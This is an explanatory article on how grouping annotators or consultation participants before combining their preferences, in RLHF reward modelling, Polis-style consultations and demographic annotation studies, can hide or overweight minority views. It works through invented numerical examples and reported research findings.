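# What is lost when annotator and stakeholder preferences are clustered before aggregation

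## What does it mean to group people before combining their preferences?

Many systems turn many people's judgements into one result. A company that builds a chatbot pays annotators to pick the better of two answers, then trains the chatbot to give answers like the ones they picked. A public body that runs an online consultation invites participants to agree or disagree with each other's comments, then publishes the comments that did best. In both cases people disagree, so the designer needs an aggregation rule, which turns their judgements into one score, ranking, label or policy.

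The simplest way to combine people's judgements is pooling, which means applying the aggregation rule to all of them at once. Designers often group people first, for example by age, country or the pattern of their answers, usually to protect minorities from a majority. Grouping can also harm minorities, because someone who disagrees with the rest of their group then affects the final result only through the group's summary.

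### Comparisons and reward models

Most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one, so developers of language models mainly collect pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. To turn the picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a positive strength. If response A has strength a and response B has strength b, then

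P(a judge prefers A to B) = a / (a + b).

When A has a strength of 3 and the alternative has a strength of 1, judges choose A three times in four. Developers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, which they call the score. The scores here are 1.10 and 0. The probability that judges choose A depends only on the gap d between the scores, and equals 1 / (1 + e^−d). Doubling the gap to 2.20 raises this probability from 75 to 90 per cent, but doubling it again adds less than nine points. Judges who strongly prefer A therefore choose it only a little more often than judges who moderately prefer it.

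A reward model extends these scores to responses that nobody has compared. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, in which the developer trains a network to output scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

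The fitting step does not depend on who made which choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes pooled judgements as the typical input. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators always prefer A and the other 30 always prefer B. The fitted gap between A and B is 0.85, the same as if all 100 annotators had each picked A seven times in ten. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person such a model describes a "mythical" user.

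Pooling of this kind amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the score each response can receive, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins against a randomly drawn rival. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this result to several independent discoveries in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They note that the Borda count favours responses with broad but moderate support over responses that some people love and others dislike.

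*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally common types of user want a text summarised. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium averages 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. The pooled method therefore ranks medium first, although two thirds of the users strongly prefer either a long or a short summary.

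### Votes in a consultation

Consultations mostly use approval votes. On Polis, an open-source platform that several governments have used, participants write comments and vote to agree or disagree with one another's comments. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) point out that choosing a short list of comments from such votes is the same problem as electing a committee. Each comment is a candidate, each "agree" is an approval, and under the simplest rule the comments with the most approvals win the seats.

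That rule can exclude very large minorities. If 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of comments and 49 per cent with another, every comment on the list may come from the first set. The votes are also sparse. In a Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on between ten and eleven of them.

### The two-stage structure

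Most grouping methods have two stages. First, the designer assigns people to groups and reduces each group's judgements to a summary, such as a label, an approval rate or a reward model. Then a rule combines the summaries. Because the rule uses only the summaries, it can't account for any differences of opinion they leave out.

Demographic grouping assigns people to groups by a recorded attribute. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings from a coffee tasting in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* and grouped the tasters by attributes such as age, gender, coffee expertise and whether they had children. Each person belongs to several such groups at once. A designer could make a separate group for every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Ten such attributes would split the study's 3,369 respondents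 into as many as 1,024 groups, with an average of about three people in each.

A designer can also let an algorithm find clusters in the answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes one way to do this for tasks such as labelling hate speech. The method measures how often each pair of annotators gives the same label, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to sort the annotators into a preset number of clusters. For each item, it then combines the labels within each cluster into one. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, cluster people by their preferences and fit a reward model to each cluster.

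A developer with several reward models must decide separately how to use them. The developer can merge them into one, perhaps by max-min training, which maximises the score of the worst-served group. The survey by Halpern and colleagues lists options that keep the models separate, such as showing the user several answers side by side or matching each user to the policy that suits them best.

Bridging algorithms fit the plan more loosely. They favour items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other, so they need to estimate who disagrees with whom. They may sort people into discrete camps or place them along an axis, as in Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach notes to posts. An axis has no boundary between groups, but a person's position on it, like group membership in other methods, determines how much that person's approval adds to the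 approval of others.

### Why designers group

The 51-to-49 consultation shows the main reason for grouping people first. The same problem arises in annotation. *Hidden Consensus* cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups and carried that bias into the models trained on the labels.

Developers also group people because most supply too few judgements for their preferences to be learned separately. Shirali and colleagues call learning at the individual level impractical and therefore sort people into types. Park and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model of one person rests on so few answers that chance can easily skew it, while a model of everyone is stable but may describe nobody. A model of a cluster falls between these, and how well it works depends on how alike the cluster's members are.

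Gölz and colleagues observe that if annotators are anonymous and each gives a single comparison, there is no pattern of answers to cluster. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can use anonymous comparisons, however many, to reliably rank responses by their average value to users. A developer therefore gains something by recording which answers came from the same person, even before grouping anyone.

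Grouping people also makes it practical to check the resulting policies. A developer can test five policies for false or dangerous answers before release, but not a separate policy for each user. Halpern and colleagues also warn in their survey that personalisation may narrow what users see and reinforce the views they already hold.

### How much pooling loses

Whether grouping is worth its drawbacks depends on how bad pooling is, and Gölz and colleagues give the clearest answer so far. They suppose that each user gets some utility between 0 and 1 from each response and chooses between responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β sets how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 5, a user picks a response worth a full point more than the alternative 99 per cent of the time, and one worth a tenth of a point more 62 per cent of the time. They measure loss by distortion,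 which is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

They prove that some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

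(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited users. That comes to 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

The proof uses an example in which a small minority has a strong preference. In it, β = 5, and a fifth of users value one response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other four fifths value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks its favourite, while the majority only slightly prefers the others. The two effects cancel, so every comparison comes out even. Yet the minority's favourite gives an average utility of about 0.20, and any other response gives 0.08. The comparisons don't reveal this difference, so a method that learns from them can pick the better response only by chance.

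Methods differ in how close they come to this floor. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores. It searches for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, and its worst-case distortion equals the floor. RLHF's distortion can reach about twice the floor as β grows, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the chatbot close to its starting model.

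Later work has softened that last result, which made pooling look very bad. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the responses that the starting model tends to produce. Where the two match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible. This weakens the case for grouping if that case rests on the claim that ordinary RLHF fails badly whenever people disagree. A stronger argument for grouping is that all these figures are averages over the whole population, so they don't show who bears the loss.

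In a study of coffee preferences, Brodkey and colleagues turned each training respondent's ratings of four coffees into one simulated comparison, trained several methods on the comparisons, and used other respondents' ratings to measure satisfaction. Two methods that learned a single policy for everyone raised average satisfaction above that of a random choice of coffee, but lowered it for several subgroups. Distortion in the worst-served group, where lower is better, averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under a method that could serve different groups differently. Random choice scored 1.12, better than either population-wide method. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data, which probably makes grouping look somewhat better than it is.

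A method that learns one policy for a group still combines its members' preferences. If membership is unrelated to what people want, the minimum loss that Gölz and colleagues found also applies within the group. The loss can shrink almost to nothing if nearly all members share a favourite response.

### Three ways to lose a view

A view can drop out of the result at different points, and the remedy depends on where.

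Some views never enter the record. The designer may not have recruited the people who hold them or asked the question that would bring them out. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) found that, across 18 Polis datasets, the platform showed voters 18.2 per cent of the statements on average. The strength of the minority's preference in the β = 5 example is also missing, since a single choice between two responses cannot convey it. No later step can restore this information without asking again or asking differently.

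Some views are recorded but then lost when a summary merges them with opposing ones. If seven annotators in a cluster mark a post as harmless and three mark it as hateful, the cluster's majority label is "harmless", the same as if all ten had agreed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that treating disagreement as noise silences minority perspectives in this way, particularly in judgements of toxicity and safety. It adds that the usual measures of data quality worsen the problem because they reward high agreement, which a project can raise by removing annotators who dissent. The merging can be undone only by someone who still has the individual labels.

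A view can also be preserved in every summary and still lose. If a group making up 5 per cent of the population has its own accurate reward model, an average weighted by population will give that model only 5 per cent of the weight. The 49 per cent in the consultation are in a similar position, because all their votes were counted but none of their comments is on the list. In such cases the designer can change the outcome without new data by changing the aggregation rule. Whether to do so is a question of fairness, because giving the 5 per cent more weight gives everyone else less.

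## When does grouping change the result, and who loses?

Grouping doesn't change the overall average score when each group's average is weighted by its size, because a group's average multiplied by its size is the sum of its members' scores. Suppose a group of 80 participants gives a proposal an average score of 6 out of 10, and a group of 20 gives it an average of 3. The weighted average is (80 × 6 + 20 × 3) / 100 = 5.4, which is also the average of all 100 individual scores. Dividing the same people into different groups would still give 5.4.

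Grouping can change the result if the designer summarizes each group by something other than its average, or combines the averages without weighting them by group size. The result then depends partly on which people share a group.

### Replacing a group with one ranking

Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, proves that with four or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet three basic conditions and also give the same result however people are grouped. The rule is first applied within each group, then applied again with each person's ranking replaced by their group's combined ranking. The outcome must always match the result of applying the rule to everyone at once. The three conditions are that the result must rank one option above another if everyone does, every person must count equally, and the rule must not favour any option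 in advance.

In one of Mori's examples, the Borda count combines the rankings of three people, here called Ann, Bob and Carol. It gives an option more points the higher a person ranks it. Ann ranks x first and is indifferent between the other options, Bob is indifferent between all of them, and Carol ranks y first and is indifferent between the rest. Pooling all three rankings produces a tie between x and y. But if Ann and Bob form a group, their combined ranking puts x first. The rule counts that ranking twice, once for each of them, so Bob's indifference becomes support for x, and x beats y. If the group passed on its total Borda points instead of a ranking, x and y would still tie, because points add up in the same way as scores.

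Mori proves a similar impossibility for three or more options even when we record how strongly each person prefers one option to another, relative to their other preferences. The setting has no common unit for comparing strength of preference between people. Where such a unit exists, simple averages pass the test. A developer who averages the scores of several reward models therefore has to assume that a point on one group's scale represents the same strength of preference as a point on another's.

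With only two options, ordinary majority voting doesn't meet all of Mori's conditions. One rule does, but it produces a tie unless everyone prefers the same option.

### Taking winners within groups

In an invented vote among 100 people in five groups of 20, an option has 11 supporters in each of three groups and none in the other two. It wins three of the five groups with only 33 of the 100 votes. If the same 33 supporters were spread evenly, six or seven to a group, it would win none. With many large groups, an option can win most of them with the support of just over a quarter of the people.

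Moving the same voters between electoral districts can change the number of seats a party wins. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) finds that the size of the possible change depends on the rule, and is smaller under a rule that gives more weight to proportionality across the whole state.

Choosing winners within groups can lose a lot of value even if every group knows exactly how much its members value each option. *The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) gives an example with seven voters in three districts. Each voter divides one point of value among three options. Each district chooses the option with the highest total value, and its choice counts in proportion to its size.

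| District | Voters | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | District's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | c |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | a |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | b |
| Total | 7 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | c |

Option c wins because the largest district chose it, by a margin of 0.1. Option a would have given the voters almost 2.8 times as much value. If the districts had reported their totals instead of their winners, a would have won.

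Much larger losses are possible. With m options and k groups of equal size and weight, the best option can be worth up to 1 + mk/2 times as much as the winner, and no rule for choosing winners within the groups can guarantee a smaller loss. With eight options and two groups of 50, the limit is 9. With groups of 95 and 5 that count equally, it rises to 153, because five people can decide the result for everyone. These extreme cases rely on ties between groups being broken in favor of the worse option.

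The researchers also tested grouping on real ratings of jokes. They repeatedly drew 100 people who had rated the same eight jokes, divided them into groups at random and compared the winner with the joke that had the highest total value. When each person voted for their favourite, using five groups raised average distortion by 3.71 per cent compared with pooling, and using 25 raised it by 6.44 per cent. They then tried 100 random divisions for each sample and kept the worst. With five equally weighted groups, average distortion was 4.81, against 1.05 with no groups. Three other voting rules gave similar results, so the choice of groups mattered far more than the choice among these rules.

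Clustering groups people by similarity rather than at random, which makes the groups differ from each other. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that a designer can always form equal-sized groups so that the option with the most first choices overall also wins the grouped vote. Their method does the opposite of clustering, making each group roughly a small copy of the whole population.

An option that everyone likes a little may lose under every division into two equal groups. One of their proofs yields an example with twelve people and four rival proposals, each with three supporters who value it at 0.79. All twelve people value a fifth, compromise proposal at 0.21. The compromise has the highest total value, 2.52 against 2.37 for each rival. If the twelve are split into any two groups of six, at least two people in each group must support the same rival, which is then worth at least 1.58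 to that group. The compromise is worth 1.26 to each group, so it loses in both.

### Equal weights, minimums and products

Designers often give groups equal weight to stop the largest from dominating. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated each country in a set of international opinion surveys as one group, whatever its population. A small model for each country predicted what share of its respondents would choose each answer. The researchers used these predictions to score a chatbot's responses, then combined the countries' scores by taking the average, the minimum or the maximum. In one version of the task, they first turned each country's shares into a ranking of the answers, which hides how closely its respondents were divided.

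Giving groups equal weight can overrule a majority of people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of a group of 900 and 80 per cent of a group of 100 approve of a proposal. Overall approval is 44 per cent, but the equal-weight average is 60 per cent, because each member of the small group counts nine times as much as each member of the large one. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides people. If the designer splits the 900 into three groups of 300, each with the same approval rate as before, the average falls to 50 per cent.

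*APPA* (2026), which proposes adjusting group weights during training, reports that simple averaging tends to favour majority groups, while using the minimum ignores useful information from all but the worst-served group. When groups have equal weights, averaging tends to favour the majority of groups, which may not contain most of the people.

Taking the minimum or product of group scores is stricter than averaging them, because one unhappy group can pull down the result. Max-min training uses the minimum, and Polis's group-aware consensus score multiplies the groups' estimated agreement rates. Both depend heavily on whether objectors share a group.

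Suppose 1,000 people vote on a statement and 100 of them object. An algorithm finds clusters of 600 and 400, with 60 objectors in the larger and 40 in the smaller. Approval is 90 per cent in each cluster, so the minimum approval rate is 0.90 and the product of the two rates is 0.81. If the algorithm instead gives the objectors a cluster of their own, approval is 100 per cent in two clusters and zero in the third, and both scores fall to zero. The table shows these invented cases and two others.

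| Clusters | Objectors in each | Size-weighted average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 600 and 400 | 60 and 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 600 and 400 | 0 and 100 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 540, 360 and 100 | 0, 0 and 100 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The votes are the same in every row. The product also falls as the number of clusters rises, even if the approval rate is the same in all of them. With 90 per cent approval in each of five clusters, the product is 0.59. A designer therefore can't compare products from two consultations without allowing for the number of clusters.

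### Differences between groups and within them

The variance of people's answers measures how much disagreement a set of group averages leaves out. Treat each person as a point, with one coordinate for each statement they voted on. The total variance is the average squared distance of these points from the overall mean, and it divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = Σ f_g |m_g − m|² + Σ f_g v_g.

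Here f_g is group g's share of the people, m_g is its mean, m is the overall mean, and v_g is the average squared distance of the group's members from their own mean. The first sum is the variance between groups, and the second is the variance within them, which disappears when each group's average replaces its members' individual values.

If approval counts as 1 and objection as 0 in the example with 100 objectors, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. When both clusters have 90 per cent approval, all of this variance lies within the clusters and none between them, so the cluster averages don't show who disagrees with whom. When the objectors have their own cluster, all of the variance lies between the clusters.

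The same formula shows how much a small group contributes. Suppose a group makes up a share f of the population, and its mean differs from the mean of everyone else by a vector d. The overall mean then lies a fraction f of the way from the others' mean towards the group's. The group's mean is (1 − f)d from the overall mean, and everyone else's is −fd from it. The variance between them is

f(1 − f)²|d|² + (1 − f)f²|d|² = f(1 − f)|d|²,

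and all of it lies along the direction of d. For an even split, f(1 − f) is 0.25. For a group of 5 per cent it is 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. Such a group has to be about 2.3 times as far from everyone else to add as much variance as an even split.

### How small groups disappear from an opinion map

Designers often simplify people's answers before clustering them, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many answers with a few axes. The first axis is the direction in which people's answers vary most, and each later axis is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Polis keeps two axes and then clusters people with the k-means algorithm, which considers at least two groups, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026).

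Keeping only two PCA axes can hide a small group even if it disagrees with everyone else on many statements. In an invented consultation, half the participants oppose the other half on ten statements, giving a variance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Participants split 30 to 70 on ten other statements, giving 10 × 0.21 = 2.1. A group of 5 per cent opposes everyone else on 40 further statements, giving 40 × 0.0475 = 1.9. If a participant's side in one division is unrelated to their side in the others, PCA keeps the first two divisions and drops the third. The small group's members are then scattered among everyone else on the map, so clustering the map cannot find them. They would have to disagree with everyone else on at least 45 statements to displace the 30-to-70 division.

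*Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives the same f(1 − f) term for a population with two classes. Its formula also multiplies the variation inside each class by that class's share, so disagreements within a small group count for less too. What PCA keeps depends on how much the classes differ as well as on their sizes. The paper proves that the main axis lines up with the difference between the classes when that difference is large enough compared with the variation inside them.

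Recruitment can also change the map. In population genetics, *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* explains how sampling some populations more heavily than others can distort where people appear on the leading axes. Opinion data have the same weakness. If a group's share of the recruited participants rises from 5 to 20 per cent while its members' opinions stay the same, its f(1 − f) factor more than triples, from 0.0475 to 0.16.

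One remedy is to choose the axes with particular groups in mind. For each group, Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025), in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, measure how far an axis falls short of the most variation any single axis could capture. They then choose the axis whose largest shortfall is smallest. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, their method treated men and women more evenly than standard PCA, with similar overall error. But the designer must know beforehand who belongs to each group, so the method can't protect a minority that nobody has identified.

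### Why k-means tends to split large groups

K-means can lose a small group even without PCA. The designer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It aims to minimise the variance within clusters, which is the same as maximising the variance between them because the total variance is fixed.

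For two clusters, that means maximising f(1 − f)|d|², where f is now one cluster's share. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, points out that for a fixed distance between the two means, this quantity is largest when the clusters are equal in size, and calls the resulting tendency the uniform effect. Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, had earlier examined how the true sizes of clusters affect the algorithm.

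In an invented example with 1,000 people, two blocs of 475 hold positions 2 units apart, and a group of 50 holds a position about 4.1 units from both. With k = 2, isolating the 50 gives a between-cluster variance of 0.76, while separating the two blocs and adding the 50 to one of them gives 0.94. The second split is better by the algorithm's measure, but it hides the most distinctive group inside a much larger cluster.

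Setting k to 3 would separate all three positions in this example, because everyone in each bloc holds exactly the same view. Real groups contain a range of views, and k-means may use an extra cluster to divide a large group again. In *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails*, Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016) generated three well-separated clusters containing 69, 29 and 2 per cent of the data. Even with k set correctly to 3, k-means split the largest cluster and failed to isolate the smallest.

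Giving more weight to points in small clusters can reduce this bias, but He notes that it also increases the influence of outliers. The method He proposes instead makes the data around each centre push other centres away, so that several centres are less likely to end up in one large cluster.

K-means also divides people when there are no distinct groups to find. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, generated 2,000 points in a single, elongated cloud. K-means cut the cloud in half, and made the same cut from every random starting point. People close to the cut but on opposite sides may agree with each other more than with most of their own cluster, yet an aggregation rule treats them as members of opposing groups.

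When the researchers used a rounder cloud with no correlation between the variables, the result depended on where the algorithm started. Repeated clusterings had an average similarity of 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. If a designer takes the minimum or product across clusters like these, a different random start could change an item's score. Even a stable result would not prove that the groups are real, as the elongated cloud shows. Grossi (2026) adds in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that k-means can leave some people far from the centre of their own cluster, because it minimises a total and does not guarantee any individual fair representation.

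### Who can lose

A small group loses its separate representation if an algorithm merges it with a larger one. In the example with two blocs of 475, the 50 people make up less than 10 per cent of their merged cluster of 525. They can decide that cluster's majority only if the other members are almost evenly divided.

A minority spread across clusters can lose even if every cluster's average is accurate. If 60 of the 600 people in one cluster object, and 40 of the 400 in the other, approval is 90 per cent in both. The combined average is then 90 per cent however the clusters are weighted, so giving the smaller cluster more weight doesn't help the objectors. The designer would have to change the groups or look at the individual votes.

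When each cluster casts one vote for its majority view, dissenters inside a large cluster have no effect on the count, even though they may outnumber entire clusters that have their own vote. Suppose a cluster of 700 contains 300 people who object to a proposal, and three other clusters of 100 each approve it unanimously. The proposal wins four votes to none, although 30% of the population objects.

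Majorities can lose too, and not only under equal-weight averages. If 990 of 1,000 people support a proposal and the ten who object form their own cluster, the minimum and the product of the clusters' support rates are both zero, so ten people can block the proposal. If there are instead 100 objectors, making up a tenth of each of two clusters, the product is 0.81.

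## Do demographic groups capture how people disagree?

Demographic groups are the easiest groups to form, because a designer only has to ask people about themselves. But arguments for using them often confuse the claim that groups differ on average with the claim that a person's group is a good guide to that person's judgement. The first can be true when the second is false, and then a method that replaces people with their group's summary will misdescribe many of them.

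### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. In an invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men judge the same comment, and 60 per cent of the women and 45 per cent of the men call it toxic. A 15-point gap is very unlikely to arise by chance with this many people. Yet two women picked at random disagree 48 per cent of the time, almost as often as a random woman and man, who disagree 51 per cent of the time.

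Knowing someone's gender therefore helps very little in predicting their label. Guessing "toxic" for everyone is right 52.5 per cent of the time, and guessing "toxic" for women and "not toxic" for men is right 57.5 per cent of the time. By the variance formula given earlier, the difference between the groups accounts for only 2.3 per cent of the total variance, and the rest lies within them. If a designer gives each group its majority label, 400 of the women and 450 of the men disagree with the label their group receives.

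*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) points out that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but that this doesn't mean every white annotator is.

### How far groups differ on average

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 annotators in the United States and Germany. Each annotator read five responses that a language model without safety filtering had written to prompts about gender, and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in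 85 per cent of cases.

The study reports that men rated responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that Black annotators rated them 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than white annotators did. These differences are smaller than they sound because the percentages describe odds. In the extended version of the paper, Ali and colleagues give them as odds ratios of 0.82 and 1.44, calculated after reducing the scale to three points. If a woman has a 50 per cent chance of giving at least a certain toxicity rating, an otherwise similar man has a 45 per cent chance. For emotional awareness, if a white annotator has a 50 per cent chance of giving at least a certain rating, an otherwise similar Black annotator has a 59 per cent chance. If a liberal has a 50 per cent chance, an otherwise similar conservative has a 56 per cent chance.

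The regression tables compare 14 categories of people with a reference category on each of the five qualities, and only seven of these 70 comparisons are statistically significant. All seven have p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so at least some of the differences are probably real. Gender was the only attribute clearly related to toxicity ratings.

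Annotators in the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black annotators, and was 0.38 among both women and men.

Even so, the choice of group affected the trained models. The researchers made copies of seven language models, training each copy on one group's ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than copies trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copies trained on white annotators' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on Black annotators' ratings. But another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. Black annotators had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, so their standard may differ from GPT-4o-mini's. The lower scores therefore don't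 show that models trained on their ratings would serve Black users worse.

### Keeping disagreement without using groups

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues ignored demographics and changed only how they combined ratings of the same response. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with no further training.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
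|---|---:|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One annotator's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all annotators agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but 1,761 responses. But averaging, which also leaves one rating per response, did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't explain all of the advantage. Unlike a majority label, an average can still reflect one annotator's dissent.

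Requiring full agreement worked worst, probably in part because it discarded most of the responses. The experiment measured only toxicity, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It didn't test whether annotators who would have lost a majority vote preferred the resulting model.

### Predicting individual annotators

If demographic groups capture how people disagree, knowing an annotator's group should make their labels easier to predict. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators. They started with a neural network that had a shared part for reading comments and a separate final layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group. For example, all annotators aged 25 to 34 shared one. As a control, they randomly shuffled annotators between groups while keeping the relative group sizes.

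Predictions using the real groups were no better than those using shuffled groups. On a score out of 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight, predictions for women scored 62.2 with no group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, and no improvement was statistically significant.

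This was a demanding test of demographic information because the network had already learned from each annotator's own labels. The test also used one attribute at a time and comments on many subjects. Orlikowski and colleagues expected group layers to help more on comments about the annotators' own groups. They cite earlier work showing, for example, that LGBTQ annotators tended to find homophobic content more toxic.

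In a later study, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues addressed some of these limits. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had judged intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating from the text alone or with the annotator's age, gender, race and education. In other versions, they gave the model an arbitrary number identifying the annotator.

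When the model had already seen other ratings by the same annotators, demographic information improved its predictions, but each annotator's identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number brought no substantial further gain. For annotators the model had never seen, demographic information made almost no difference.

The two results seem to conflict, since a real link between demographics and ratings should also help with new people. Annotators with a unique combination of attributes explain the difference. One dataset, for example, contained only one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no education beyond high school, so those four attributes identified him as an ID number would. The model improved most for such annotators and showed no consistent or substantial gain for people with common combinations.

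Orlikowski and colleagues also found that annotators' ID numbers helped the model predict the spread of ratings on texts that annotators disagreed about. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement may therefore gain more from recording which ratings came from the same person than from recording that person's demographics.

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) also cites an analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, gender, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which personal attributes usually explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in annotations. Grouping annotators by attributes this weak and keeping only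 each group's average would discard more than 90 per cent of the variance.

### Evidence that demographic structure can help

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks et al., 2025) reports more encouraging results. It uses a mixture of experts, a neural network made up of several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that selects two or three of them for each input. The gate bases its selection on the text, the annotator's demographics and a learned representation of the individual annotator. Annotators with similar backgrounds can therefore share an expert, but the model doesn't have to treat everyone in a group identically.

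The researchers compared this model with five others on five datasets. On toxicity, it had the lowest average error for every demographic attribute they examined. It also did best on most attributes for offensiveness and for ratings of how well doctors communicate with patients. On conversational safety, where demographics predicted ratings only weakly, a fine-tuned Llama model did best.

These gains don't show that demographics alone can predict how a new annotator will judge something. The model also learned about individual annotators, many of whom appeared in both the training and test data. The overlap was 85 per cent or more in four datasets but only 40 per cent for toxicity, where the model had its clearest success, so overlap may not fully explain the gains.

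The findings of Xu and colleagues and Orlikowski and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Demographic structure may help a model learn from sparse individual data when attributes are related to ratings and each combination of attributes has plenty of examples. The toxicity data averaged 213 ratings per combination, against 44 for politeness. Even then, Xu and colleagues warn that the model's predictions may reflect group tendencies more than individual preferences, especially for people in under-represented or intersecting groups.

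### Using a language model to stand in for a group

Recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, so some researchers use sociodemographic prompting instead. They tell a language model to take the role of, for example, a Black woman when judging a text, and treat its answer as an estimate of how Black women would respond.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled. They compared the distribution of each model's predicted ratings with the distribution in the real group, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. In one of their examples, four men and four women rate a comment on a scale from A, "not offensive at all", to E, "very offensive". Two men choose B and two choose C. Two women choose A, one chooses C and one chooses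 E. If A counts as 0, E as 1 and the other letters are evenly spaced, both groups average 0.375.

Their similarity score measures how far ratings would have to move to turn one spread into the other:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps moved) / 4.

The men's and women's ratings in the example are one step apart on average, which gives a similarity of 0.75, where identical spreads score 1.

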